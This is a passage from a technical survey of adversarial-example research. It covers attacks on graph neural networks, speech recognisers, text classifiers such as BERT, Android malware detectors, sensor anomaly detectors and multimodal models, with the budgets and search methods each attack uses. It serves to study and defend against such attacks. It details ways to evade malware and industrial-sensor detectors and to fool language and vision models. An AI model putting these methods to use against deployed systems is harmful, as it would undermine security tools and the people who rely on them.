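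The final values must still be converted into whole flips. Xu and colleagues treat each sᵢ as the probability of a flip, draw 20 random graphs, discard any that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest. In the example, about a quarter of draws would contain more than one flip and about a quarter would contain none, so a single draw would be a poor choice.

The table shows their error rates at a budget of 5% of edges. In the "fixed" columns, the GCN keeps the weights it learned on the original graph. The greedy attack is a version of Metattack without retraining.

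| Attack | Cora, fixed | Citeseer, fixed | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% | – | – |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% | – | – |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% | – | – |
| Metattack | 22.7% | 31.2% | 29.6% | 39.7% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% | – | – |
| PGD, margin | 27.8% | 37.1% | – | – |
| Min-max, cross-entropy | 26.4% | 34.1% | 30.8% | 37.5% |
| Min-max, margin | 26.0% | 34.7% | 30.5% | 39.6% |

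Against fixed weights, PGD beat the greedy attack by 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points. The min-max attack is for models that retrain. It alternates between 20 steps that adjust the weights to undo the damage and one PGD step on the flips. This avoids differentiating through all of training. Its results are close to Metattack's, slightly better on Cora and slightly worse on Citeseer. Xu and colleagues warn that the retrained weights this procedure produces may be poor for reasons unrelated to the attack, so the last two columns are weaker evidence than the first two.

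### Spending the budget on the right nodes

When an attack targets a single image, the whole budget goes to that image, so it does no harm if the loss keeps rising after the label has changed. In a global attack, all nodes share one budget of edge flips, so each flip used on a node that is already misclassified leaves one fewer for the others. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found that cross-entropy often rose on large graphs while accuracy stayed the same. On PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 papers, an attack with a 1% budget used much of it on nodes that the GCN had misclassified before the attack.

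This happens because the gradient of cross-entropy is largest for the nodes with the lowest probability on the correct class. The table compares four losses on three nodes in a two-class problem. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as the node's logit margin falls, so the attack uses more of its budget on nodes with higher numbers.

| Node | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Tanh margin |
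|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Barely correct | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Confidently correct | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy puts twice as much weight on the misclassified node as on the one whose label a small change could flip. The Carlini–Wagner loss gives no weight to misclassified nodes but equal weight to the other two, so the attacker can use up edge changes on confident nodes without changing any of their labels. Masked cross-entropy, which Geisler and colleagues propose, counts only correctly classified nodes and puts them in the right order. They prove that attacking nodes in this order is optimal under the simplifying assumptions that the attacked nodes share no neighbourhood and that the number of edge changes needed to flip a node's label depends only on its margin.

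With a greedy attack on PubMed, masked cross-entropy reduced accuracy by twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy. With PGD it hardly helped. One reason that Geisler and colleagues suggest lies in the projection. As soon as a node crosses the decision boundary, its gradient becomes zero, but the projection continues to subtract μ from its flips, so the node drifts back across the boundary and the attack has to start on it again. Their other loss avoids this:

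tanh(highest wrong logit − correct logit)

The loss is nearly flat for nodes that are confidently classified, whether correctly or incorrectly, but it is still steep just past the decision boundary. PGD therefore pushes each node well into the wrong class before shifting its focus to other nodes.

Xu and colleagues found almost no difference between cross-entropy and a margin loss on Cora, but this doesn't contradict the claim above. They did not try the tanh margin, and Geisler and colleagues expect the choice of loss to matter most when the budget is small relative to the number of nodes.

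### Graphs too large for a full matrix

PGD stores a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Metattack's does too, and it also stores the weights from every training step. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for an ordinary graphics card at roughly 20,000 nodes, and for PubMed they used an approximation that avoids storing those weights. Geisler and colleagues compare the memory needed for a full adjacency matrix with that needed for the existing edges alone.

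| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.2 MB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

The attack itself needs several times the size of the matrix, or about 20 GB for PubMed. Their alternative, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), looks at only b pairs at a time:

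1. Draw b random pairs of nodes and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these probabilities and project them onto the budget.
3. Keep the pairs with a positive probability and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half of the pairs are still positive, drop the lowest so that half of the block is new.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs and fine-tune the probabilities.
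5. Sample whole flips, as in the PGD attack.

The extra memory grows with b instead of with the square of the number of nodes, although b must be larger than the budget. The attack never examines most of the pairs. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), for example, an attack on the arXiv graph used blocks of a million pairs for 200 rounds and then fine-tuned the best block for 50 more. These rounds covered at most 200 million of the graph's 14.3 billion pairs, or 1.4%.

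On Cora-ML, where both methods fit in memory, the restriction did not weaken the attack. With a budget of 10% of edges, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and PGD on the full matrix reduced it to 66.2%. A greedy version of the block method reduced it to 62.2%. Many different sets of edges seem to do similar damage, so the attacker doesn't need to find a particular one. On larger graphs the block size mattered more, though extra rounds made up for a small block. Training a model on arXiv and attacking it took less than two minutes in total.

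The largest graph on which Geisler and colleagues ran a global attack was Products, a graph of items for sale. Flipping about 2% of its edges, more than a million, brought accuracy below 60%, the level of a neural network that ignores the edges. Training a three-layer GCN on this graph takes about 30 GB, so the model's memory use limits the size of the attack as much as the search does. Their attack on Papers100M was local and ran in 11 GB, using PPRGo, a neural network that needs only one round of neighbour averaging.

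PR-BCD as described is an evasion attack. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines PR-BCD's block sampling with gradients computed through training, which also makes poisoning feasible on larger graphs.

### Graph transformers and labels for whole graphs

All of these attacks need a model whose output changes smoothly as an edge's weight goes from 0 to 1, and graph transformers do not meet that condition. In a graph transformer, every node can draw on every other node through learned attention weights, and information about the edges comes from inputs such as each node's degree or the distance between two nodes. These inputs are often whole numbers that the model looks up in a table, so a fractional edge weight can produce a value, such as a degree of 2.4, that has no entry.

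In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) replace such parts with smooth versions. A smooth version has to agree with the original model on every real graph, change continuously between graphs and add little computation. In Graphormer, one of the five transformers they attack, a node of degree 2.4 gets 60% of the table entry for degree 2 and 40% of the entry for degree 3. For distances, an edge's length is the reciprocal of its weight, so an edge of weight 0.1 has length 10. Adding this edge between two nodes that are three links apart leaves their distance at 3. An edge of weight 0.5 has length 2, so adding it would reduce the distance to 2.

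Some of Foth and colleagues' tests concern whole-graph classification, in which the model combines its descriptions of all the nodes and predicts one label for the graph. The budget then applies to a single graph, as it would to a single image, and doesn't have to be divided between nodes. Foth and colleagues maximise the sum of the wrong classes' logits minus the correct class's logit. With two classes, this is the negative of the margin, but with more it can be higher for a perturbation that leaves the prediction correct than for one that makes it wrong, as cross-entropy can. For example, logits of 2 for the correct class and 1.5 for each of three others give 2.5, although the prediction is correct, while logits of 2 for the correct class and 2.5, −2 and −2 for the others give −3.5, although the prediction is wrong.

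The most damaging attacks add new nodes instead of rewiring existing ones. Foth and colleagues tested this method, called node injection, on Politifact and Gossipcop, two collections of graphs that trace how news stories spread online. Changing 2% of the edges was enough to halve a model's accuracy. Some transformers were more fragile than ordinary graph neural networks.

### Attacking without access to the model

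Metattack counts as a black-box attack because it never uses the victim model, only the graph and the known labels. How well its changes transfer varies widely with the victim model and the dataset. At a 5% budget, Meta-Self raised Column Network's error on Cora-ML from 17.3% to 20.3%, less than half the increase for the GCN. DeepWalk's error rose from 20.3% to 28.1% on Cora-ML, did not rise on Citeseer, and rose from 5.3% to 59.0% on PolBlogs, which is worse than guessing between the two classes.

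An attacker who sees only part of the graph does less damage. Zügner and Günnemann gave the attacker a connected sample with 30% of Cora-ML's nodes and copied the resulting changes into the full graph. The GCN's error rose from 16.6% to 21.2%.

A comparison of local attacks by Geisler and colleagues indicates how much using a surrogate lowers an attack's success rate. PR-BCD attacked each model directly, while SGA computed its flips on a simplified linear GCN. On arXiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's links, PR-BCD succeeded on 91% of targets and SGA on 83% when the victim was the linear model itself. When the victim was an ordinary GCN, the rates were 92% and 58%. SGA also restricts its flips to a small part of the graph, which may explain the gap on the linear model, but most of the gap on the GCN probably comes from the surrogate.

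An attacker who can query the model can also learn from its answers, as RL-S2V did for edges. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) lists a 2023 method by Ju and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning in this way to inject nodes without gradients.

### Changing features and leaving the edges alone

Sometimes the attacker can change a node's features but not its edges. Feature changes seem to be less effective than edge changes. On Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann let Metattack change either one at each step. The GCN's error was 37.2%, compared with 38.6% when the attack made the same total number of changes to edges only. They suspect that changing one word in a node's features should not count the same as changing one edge.

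For features, Mafi and colleagues derive the best attack as a formula. They assume a GCN without its nonlinear functions, features that can take any real value, and an attacker who can change every node. The budget limits the Frobenius norm of the change ΔX, which is the Euclidean length of all its entries together. Under these assumptions, the change in the scores after L layers is

Â^L ΔX W

and the attacker wants to make it as large as possible. The graph and the weights can then be treated separately.

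Multiplying a list of node values by Â never increases its Euclidean length, and in a connected graph only one pattern keeps its full length. That pattern has the value √dᵢ at node i, where dᵢ is the node's degree counting its self-link. After multiplication, the value at node i is a sum of dᵢ terms, each equal to √dⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ) = 1/√dᵢ, so it is still √dᵢ. The pattern therefore passes through any number of layers without shrinking. The best attack takes the mix of features that the weight matrix W stretches most and adds it to every node in proportion to √dᵢ. A node with eight links (dᵢ = 9) therefore gets a change 1.5 times as large as a node with three (dᵢ = 4).

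The formula maximises the change in the scores, not the number of errors, and a large change may leave a confident node's label the same. An attack can sometimes change the real network's output by more than the linear model's optimum, although Mafi and colleagues state that this optimum is an upper bound. For example, suppose a hidden layer has two units with weights 1 and −1, and the output adds them. Without the nonlinear function, the two units always cancel, so no attack can change the output. With a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, raising the input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1.

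Ordinary PGD did more damage than the formula to real two-layer GCNs on Cora-ML and PubMed. Under the same budget, PGD lowered accuracy on Cora-ML by 76.2 percentage points, the formula by 57.4 and a single gradient step by 50.0. On PubMed, PGD lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, the single step by 47.8 and the formula by 43.7. The formula did better on three small graphs of web pages in which linked pages mostly belong to different classes. There it produced an average error rate 6.5 to 11.9 points higher than the best gradient attack did. These graphs don't meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD's results on two of them varied widely between runs.

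Xaviar and Ardakanian consider a more restricted attacker in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025). A graph neural network monitors sensors, such as those in a water plant, and raises an alarm when a reading differs too much from its forecast. The attacker wants to hide a real anomaly at one sensor or trigger a false alarm there, but can't touch that sensor or alter the graph. The attacker may control at most five other sensors and change each of their readings by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the terms used for images, this budget combines an ℓ0 limit on nodes with an ℓ∞ limit on values.

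Trying every set of five sensors would take too long, so the attack, BETA, narrows the choice before changing any readings. The attacker queries the detector to train a surrogate, runs a tool that identifies the connections with the most influence on the target, and keeps the five best-connected sensors among those they link. PGD then computes the changes to their readings. The table shows the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies it finds, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

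| Data | Sensors | No attack | Random values at five sensors | BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SJVAir (air quality) | 41 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 51 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 127 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

BETA did more harm than the random attack with much smaller changes, although the random attack could replace a reading with any value in its range. BETA's search took only ten steps of 0.01, which can't cross a permitted range 0.2 wide, so a longer run might do better.

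The update rule in the published algorithm multiplies the readings themselves, rather than the changes to them, by a mask that is zero for every sensor outside the chosen five. Taken literally, this would set all the other readings to zero, including the target's. The surrounding text describes changing only the chosen sensors, so this may be a notation error, but if the code does the same, the scores overstate what the attack can do within its budget. Xaviar and Ardakanian also assume that the attacker knows the graph and can intercept every sensor's data before sending the altered readings.

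## How is the budget set for text, speech, malware and other data?

An attacker can change a pixel or a sensor reading slightly because both are numbers. A recording of speech is also a list of numbers, but a numerically small change can still be easy to hear. An attacker can't make a similarly small change to a word or a program instruction. For speech, text and programs, researchers have mostly replaced the distance limit ε with a rule about what must stay the same, such as how a recording sounds, what a sentence means or what a program does.

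### Speech: loudness relative to the recording

The recordings in this research contain 16,000 values per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording, in decibels:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

A perturbation at −20 dB peaks at a tenth of the recording's highest value, and one at −40 dB peaks at a hundredth. A decibel limit is therefore an ℓ∞ budget that grows with the recording's highest value. If that value is 10,000, a limit of −31 dB allows changes of up to about 280.

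Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text neural network, and counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched a chosen phrase exactly. An untargeted attack would be of little use, since it might only turn "sentence" into "sentense". DeepSpeech splits a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every character, including a blank. It then merges consecutive repeated characters and drops the blanks, so a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Many character sequences produce the same phrase, so the loss is the negative logarithm of their combined probability.

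Carlini and Wagner adapted their ℓ∞ attack on images to speech. They lowered a decibel limit on the perturbation after each success until the search found no solution. They tried ten random target phrases on each of 100 recordings, and every attack succeeded. The average perturbation was −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. 95% of perturbations were between −45 and −15 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak is almost a fifth of the recording's.

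A second loss, which stops raising a character's score once it is the highest in its frame, reduced the average to −38 dB. (The printed formula subtracts the scores in the wrong order and would lower the wanted character's score.) These quieter examples worked reliably only when DeepSpeech took the most likely character in each frame. When it compared whole phrases, the transcript was often close to the target but not identical. The attack also made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as chosen sentences, at an average of −20 dB.

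### Speech: what a listener can hear

The decibel limit treats every part of a recording alike, but people hear some changes much better than others. *Dompteur* (2021) gives the example of a loud tone at 1 kHz, which raises the hearing threshold for nearby frequencies. Sounds at those frequencies are inaudible if they fall below the raised threshold, an effect called frequency masking. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used the kind of hearing model found in MP3 compression to make adversarial noise less noticeable.

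Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculate a masking threshold for each recording as follows:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 values, about an eighth of a second each, and compute the power at each frequency.
2. Find the peaks that are loud enough to hear and louder than anything close to them in frequency.
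3. For each peak, estimate how far it raises the hearing threshold on either side.
4. Combine these estimates with the threshold in silence.

The attack then adds a penalty to the loss, equal to the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold. Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 40, 25 and 10 dB, and the perturbation reaches 35, 30 and 5 dB. Only the second value exceeds its threshold, by 5 dB, so the penalty is 5/3, or about 1.7. The perturbation is loudest at the first frequency, but it adds nothing to the penalty there because the recording masks sounds below 40 dB at that frequency.

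Minimising this penalty from the start proved difficult, so Qin and colleagues first look for a small perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit. They then remove the limit and minimise the loss and the penalty together, increasing the penalty's weight while the attack works and reducing it when the attack fails. Because the penalty is not a strict limit, the final perturbation can exceed the threshold in places.

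They attacked Lingvo, another speech recogniser, with 1,000 recordings from audiobooks. Lingvo transcribed every altered recording exactly as the attacker wanted, but only 58.6% of the originals without an error. They then recruited 80 listeners online, excluded three who failed simple checks, and compared their altered recordings with ones made by Carlini and Wagner's method.

| Question | Unaltered recording | Qin and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
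|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (share answering yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of two clips sounds more natural? (share choosing the original) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? (share answering yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

For clips heard on their own, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. When listeners could compare a clip with the original, they picked the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The masked perturbations were therefore hard to notice but not completely inaudible. The test also contradicts the description of the earlier perturbations in "Audio Adversarial Examples" as "nearly inaudible", at least for the versions made to fool Lingvo.

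Neither kind of example ever succeeded in a simulation of being played aloud in a room. Qin and colleagues then made examples that had to work across many simulated rooms, and about half still worked after they added the masking penalty. But listeners heard noise in 83% of these examples, compared with 6% of the unaltered recordings in the same test. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) include the hearing model and the room simulation in a single search, and also test their examples through real loudspeakers.

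### Text: swapping characters and words

Limiting the number of changes to a text can keep most of it intact, but it doesn't hide the changes, because a reader can see any of them. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) limits the number of changes in attacks that replace single characters.

A neural network can read a character as a list with a 1 for that character and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated increase in the loss is therefore

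∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

If the gradient is 0.9 for "P" and −0.2 for "d", replacing "d" with "P" should raise the loss by about 1.1. One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible single-character replacement, and a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet has 13,800 of them. As with edge flips on a graph, the estimate can be wrong. To choose several replacements, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising partly altered texts at each step and recomputes the gradients for each.

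In one news item, HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", and the classifier's predicted topic went from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. With a budget of 10% of the characters, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items tested, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. The typos were visible to people, but their median accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.5% on original texts to 85.7% on altered ones.

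Swapping whole words is riskier, since one swap can turn "good" into "bad" and change the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and did not replace common words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two swaps made a sentiment classifier mislabel only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, also restrict swaps to near-synonyms but allow many more swaps. They represent each word as a point in a space where synonyms have been moved together and antonyms apart. For a chosen word, the attack takes up to eight of its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, keeps the four that best fit the sentence according to a language model, and picks the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

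The attack searches with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 60 altered versions of the text, combines pairs of successful versions by taking each word from one or the other at random, and makes another swap in each result. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds. With a budget of 20% of the words, the attack changed the predicted sentiment of 97% of film reviews. Making one swap after another without combining versions succeeded on only 52% of the reviews. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the attack succeeded on 70% of examples with a budget of 25%.

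### One sentence with two swaps

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the limit on their attack, TextFooler, as

Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

Sim is a similarity score from a neural network that compares whole sentences. Here ε is the lowest similarity allowed, so a larger ε gives the attacker less freedom, the opposite of its effect on images.

TextFooler needs only the model's output probabilities. It deletes each word in turn to see how much the prediction depends on it, then replaces the most important words first. One published example changes "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore". The model has to decide whether this sentence follows from a description of a child holding a beach ball. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the search could find these two swaps.

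| Step | Sentence | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The child is at the beach | 0.80 |
| Delete "child" | The is at the beach | 0.65 |
| Delete "beach" | The child is at the | 0.45 |
| First swap, option 1 | The child is at the coast | 0.62 |
| First swap, option 2 | The child is at the shore | 0.55 |
| Second swap, option 1 | The kid is at the shore | 0.52 |
| Second swap, option 2 | The youngster is at the shore | 0.40 |

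Deleting "beach" has the larger effect, so the attack replaces that word first and keeps "shore". The model still predicts the correct label, so a budget of one swap would not have been enough. After the second swap, it predicts a wrong label with a probability of 0.48.

A longer sentence with ten replaceable words and 50 synonyms for each has 112,500 possible two-word swaps. TextFooler would try at most ten deletions and 100 replacements, but it could miss the best pair, as Nettack's greedy search could.

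Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews. The attack reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing an average of 16.7% of the words. When it chose words at random instead of ranking them, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

The published algorithm compares each new sentence with the version before the latest swap, but the formula compares it with the original. If the code follows the algorithm, several small shifts in meaning could add up to a large one. A single synonym can also change the correct label. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a description of a running kid implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running".

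### Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

Both groups asked people to check their altered texts. Alzantot and colleagues found that 92.3% of volunteers' answers matched the original sentiment. Jin and colleagues found that people's labels for original and altered film reviews agreed 92% of the time, with an average similarity score of 0.91 out of 1.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that asking about similarity was too lenient, because two sentences can look similar when only a few words differ. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the minimum acceptable average. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

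A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. In a test on short reviews, readers correctly judged whether a sentence was real or altered by TextFooler 69.2% of the time. In one altered review, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". In another, "riveting" became "baffling", which turns praise into criticism, so the classifier's new label may well have been right.

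Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and they rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. The original word threshold was 0.7 according to Jin and colleagues' paper, but 0.5 according to Morris and colleagues. The table shows the results for BERT on three review datasets and two sentence-pair datasets.

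| Data | Meaning score, original limits | Meaning score, stricter limits | Success rate, original limits | Success rate, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

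The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, success on short reviews of films rose from 10.6% to 52.9%, but removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

A better search might have found more examples under the stricter limits, but switching to a genetic algorithm made little difference. Its success rate on short film reviews was 12.0%, and it used about 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's search. It also did better than TextFooler's search under the original limits, by 95.0% to 91.1%. Jin and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking, but they had compared attacks that used different limits. This is like comparing two image attacks with different values of ε and attributing the difference to the search.

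These results cover only synonym swaps. An attacker who rewrites whole sentences can often preserve the meaning while exceeding these limits, and Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would withstand such attacks. Even under the stricter limits, the average meaning score on Yelp remained slightly below 4, the standard they had set.

### Malware: changing features or changing programs

An attacker who changes a malicious app doesn't need to hide the changes from users, but the app must still work. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, studied detectors that describe an Android app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks to use the camera. The average app has 48 of these features.

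Grosse and colleagues only add features, so as not to break the app, as Biggio and colleagues had done with PDF files. They add them only to the app's manifest, a file that lists its components and the permissions it requests, where each addition takes one extra line. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to find the permitted feature that most raises the probability of "harmless", adds it and recomputes the gradient. It stops after 20 additions, which is an ℓ1 limit because each feature is either present (1) or absent (0).

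Across the networks tested, the attack fooled the detector on 35% to 84% of the malware it had previously caught. For networks with two layers of 200 units, the attack fooled the detector on 63% to 78% and added 11 to 15 features on average. Detectors trained only on features from the manifest did worse, missing up to 99% of malware, because the attacker could add any feature the detector used.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, point out that a security tool could detect and remove unused permissions before the detector examines the app. More generally, they distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a model receives, from the problem space, which contains the actual programs. An image attack can write its result straight back into the pixels, but an altered list of features may not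 correspond to any working program. They therefore set four requirements for an attack on real objects:

- The attacker must have a way to make each change automatically.
- The altered object must still do what it did before. For programs, automated tests have to check this, because no general method can decide whether two programs behave identically.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
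- The attack must survive processing that comes before the model, such as the removal of unused code.

Changing a real program can also alter features that the attacker did not mean to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 1.0 and flags anything above zero. Adding a feature with a weight of −1.2 would lower the score to −0.2, and the detector would no longer flag the app. But if the attacker has to copy that feature from a harmless app, and the copied code also contains two features with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.2 and the detector still flags the app.

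"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" describes an attack that copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. In tests on 170,000 apps, it evaded DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a hardened version called Sec-SVM. Producing each altered app took a few minutes on average. The paper also argues that a cap on the number of changed features matters less for attacks on real programs.

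*DroidBreaker* (2026) fixed this attack's original code and retested it. The fixed attack always succeeded, but changed an average of 20.7 features on DREBIN and 26.6 on Sec-SVM. DroidBreaker's own attack on real apps changed 1.0 and 6.2 features on average, as few as an attack that edits the features directly. *DroidBreaker* reports that copying code in this way can alter hundreds of program components to change a single feature. A small number of changed features can therefore mean a large change to the program.

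### Point clouds, tables and agents

A 3D point cloud describes an object by the coordinates of points on its surface, often measured by a laser scanner. The coordinates are continuous, so PGD works, and the budget can limit how far each point moves. The attacker may also add or remove points, which can leave the two clouds without a one-to-one match, so a common alternative is to measure the distance from each point in the altered cloud to the nearest point in the original. The budget can then limit either the average or the largest of these distances, which can be very different. If one point out of 1,000 is a metre from the nearest original point and the rest stay in place, the average distance is a millimetre but the largest is a metre.

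In tabular data, such as loan applications, columns have different units, so a single ε for age and income makes no sense. The attacker can scale each column by its usual spread, or assign a penalty to each change, as Dalvi and colleagues did for spam. Some columns also depend on others. If an applicant has an income of 40,000 and a debt of 10,000, the debt-to-income ratio is 0.25. Lowering the debt to 8,000 must also lower the ratio to 0.20, but ordinary PGD treats the ratio as a separate number and can produce an impossible record. The search therefore has to recalculate dependent columns after each step and keep fixed ones, such as date of birth, unchanged.

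A reinforcement-learning agent chooses a series of actions based on what it observes. Attackers can alter the images it receives, as Carlini and Wagner mention, and limit the change to each image with an ordinary ε. A wrong action is not always harmful, since steering left instead of right matters near an obstacle but hardly at all on an empty road. An attacker who wants to lower the agent's total reward should therefore consider the later consequences of each wrong action, especially if a second budget limits how many images the attacker can alter.

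### Images that mislead multimodal models

A multimodal model takes a picture, often with a written question, and returns text. The attacker can keep the same ℓ∞ budget on the picture as for an image classifier, since the pixels are still continuous, and only the loss has to change. Some models classify a picture by comparing it with written labels and choosing the closest match. Against these models, the attacker can minimise the margin, using similarities in place of class scores.

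When a model describes pictures, the attacker can choose a false description and raise the probability of each of its words, given the picture and the preceding words. If the model gives the three words of "a red bus" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the phrase has a probability of 0.01 and the loss (the negative natural logarithm of that probability) is about 4.6. PGD changes the picture to reduce this loss.

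It is harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded on a model that describes images than on a classifier, because two different descriptions can both be correct, such as "a puppy on a lawn" and "a dog on grass". An attacker can require the output to match a chosen description exactly, as Carlini and Wagner did with speech transcriptions, or ask people to judge whether the description is false. The limit on the input is as clear as it is for other image attacks, but measuring the error raises the same questions about meaning as attacks on text.

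| Data | Constraint | Search | Who or what judges the change small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, Carlini and Wagner | Peak loudness relative to the recording | Gradient steps under a falling limit | The decibel scale, with listeners in a later test |
| Speech, Qin and colleagues | Penalty above the masking threshold | Gradient steps in two stages | A model of hearing, then listeners |
| Text, HotFlip | Number of changed characters | Gradient scores and beam search | A count, then readers who name the topic |
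| Text, Alzantot and colleagues | Near-synonyms and a share of the words | Genetic algorithm | Word distances and a language model, then readers |
| Text, TextFooler | Word and sentence similarity | Word ranking, then greedy swaps | Similarity models, then readers |
| Malware, Grosse and colleagues | At most 20 added features | Greedy choice by gradient | A count |
| Malware, Pierazzi and colleagues | Working, plausible programs | Copying code from harmless apps | Automated tests and human inspection |
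| 3D point clouds | Distance moved, or points added and removed | Gradient steps | A geometric distance |
| Tabular data | Scaled changes or costs, with valid records | Gradient steps with recalculated columns | Rules for valid records |
| Agents' observations | ε per image, sometimes a limit on the number of images | Gradient steps that consider later reward | The norm |
| Pictures for multimodal models | ε on pixel values | PGD on the probability of a label or description | The norm |

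## Does a small budget make a change imperceptible?

Most attacks on image classifiers count a change as small if its norm is small, without asking anyone to look at the result. Papers justify this with three different claims, which they often run together:

- The change is invisible. A person who compares the original with the altered input cannot tell them apart.
- The correct label is the same. A person would still call the altered picture a panda.
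- The change would escape detection. Nobody who receives only the altered input, and no program that checks it, would suspect tampering.

One of these can be true without the others. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes people who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and crop the picture so that a copyright filter doesn't recognise it. Viewers can see the cropping, but it is still the same match. In the listening tests on masked audio, people rarely reported noise in an altered clip heard alone, but they picked out the original more often than chance when they heard both. A program may also find statistical traces of a change that no person can see.

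### Where the values of ε come from

The smallest commonly used ε is the best justified. An 8-bit image stores each colour value in steps of 1/255 of the range and discards anything finer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that a classifier should not treat two inputs differently if every difference between them is smaller than the sensor or the file can record, at least when the classes are well separated. The ε of 0.007 in the panda example is one such step, and the argument does not cover larger changes.

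A budget of 8/255 allows eight steps up or down, so each colour value can take any of 17 levels. Mądry and colleagues used this budget on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. They write that the perturbation set should capture perceptual similarity, and they leave better measures of it to future research, but they don't explain how they chose either budget.

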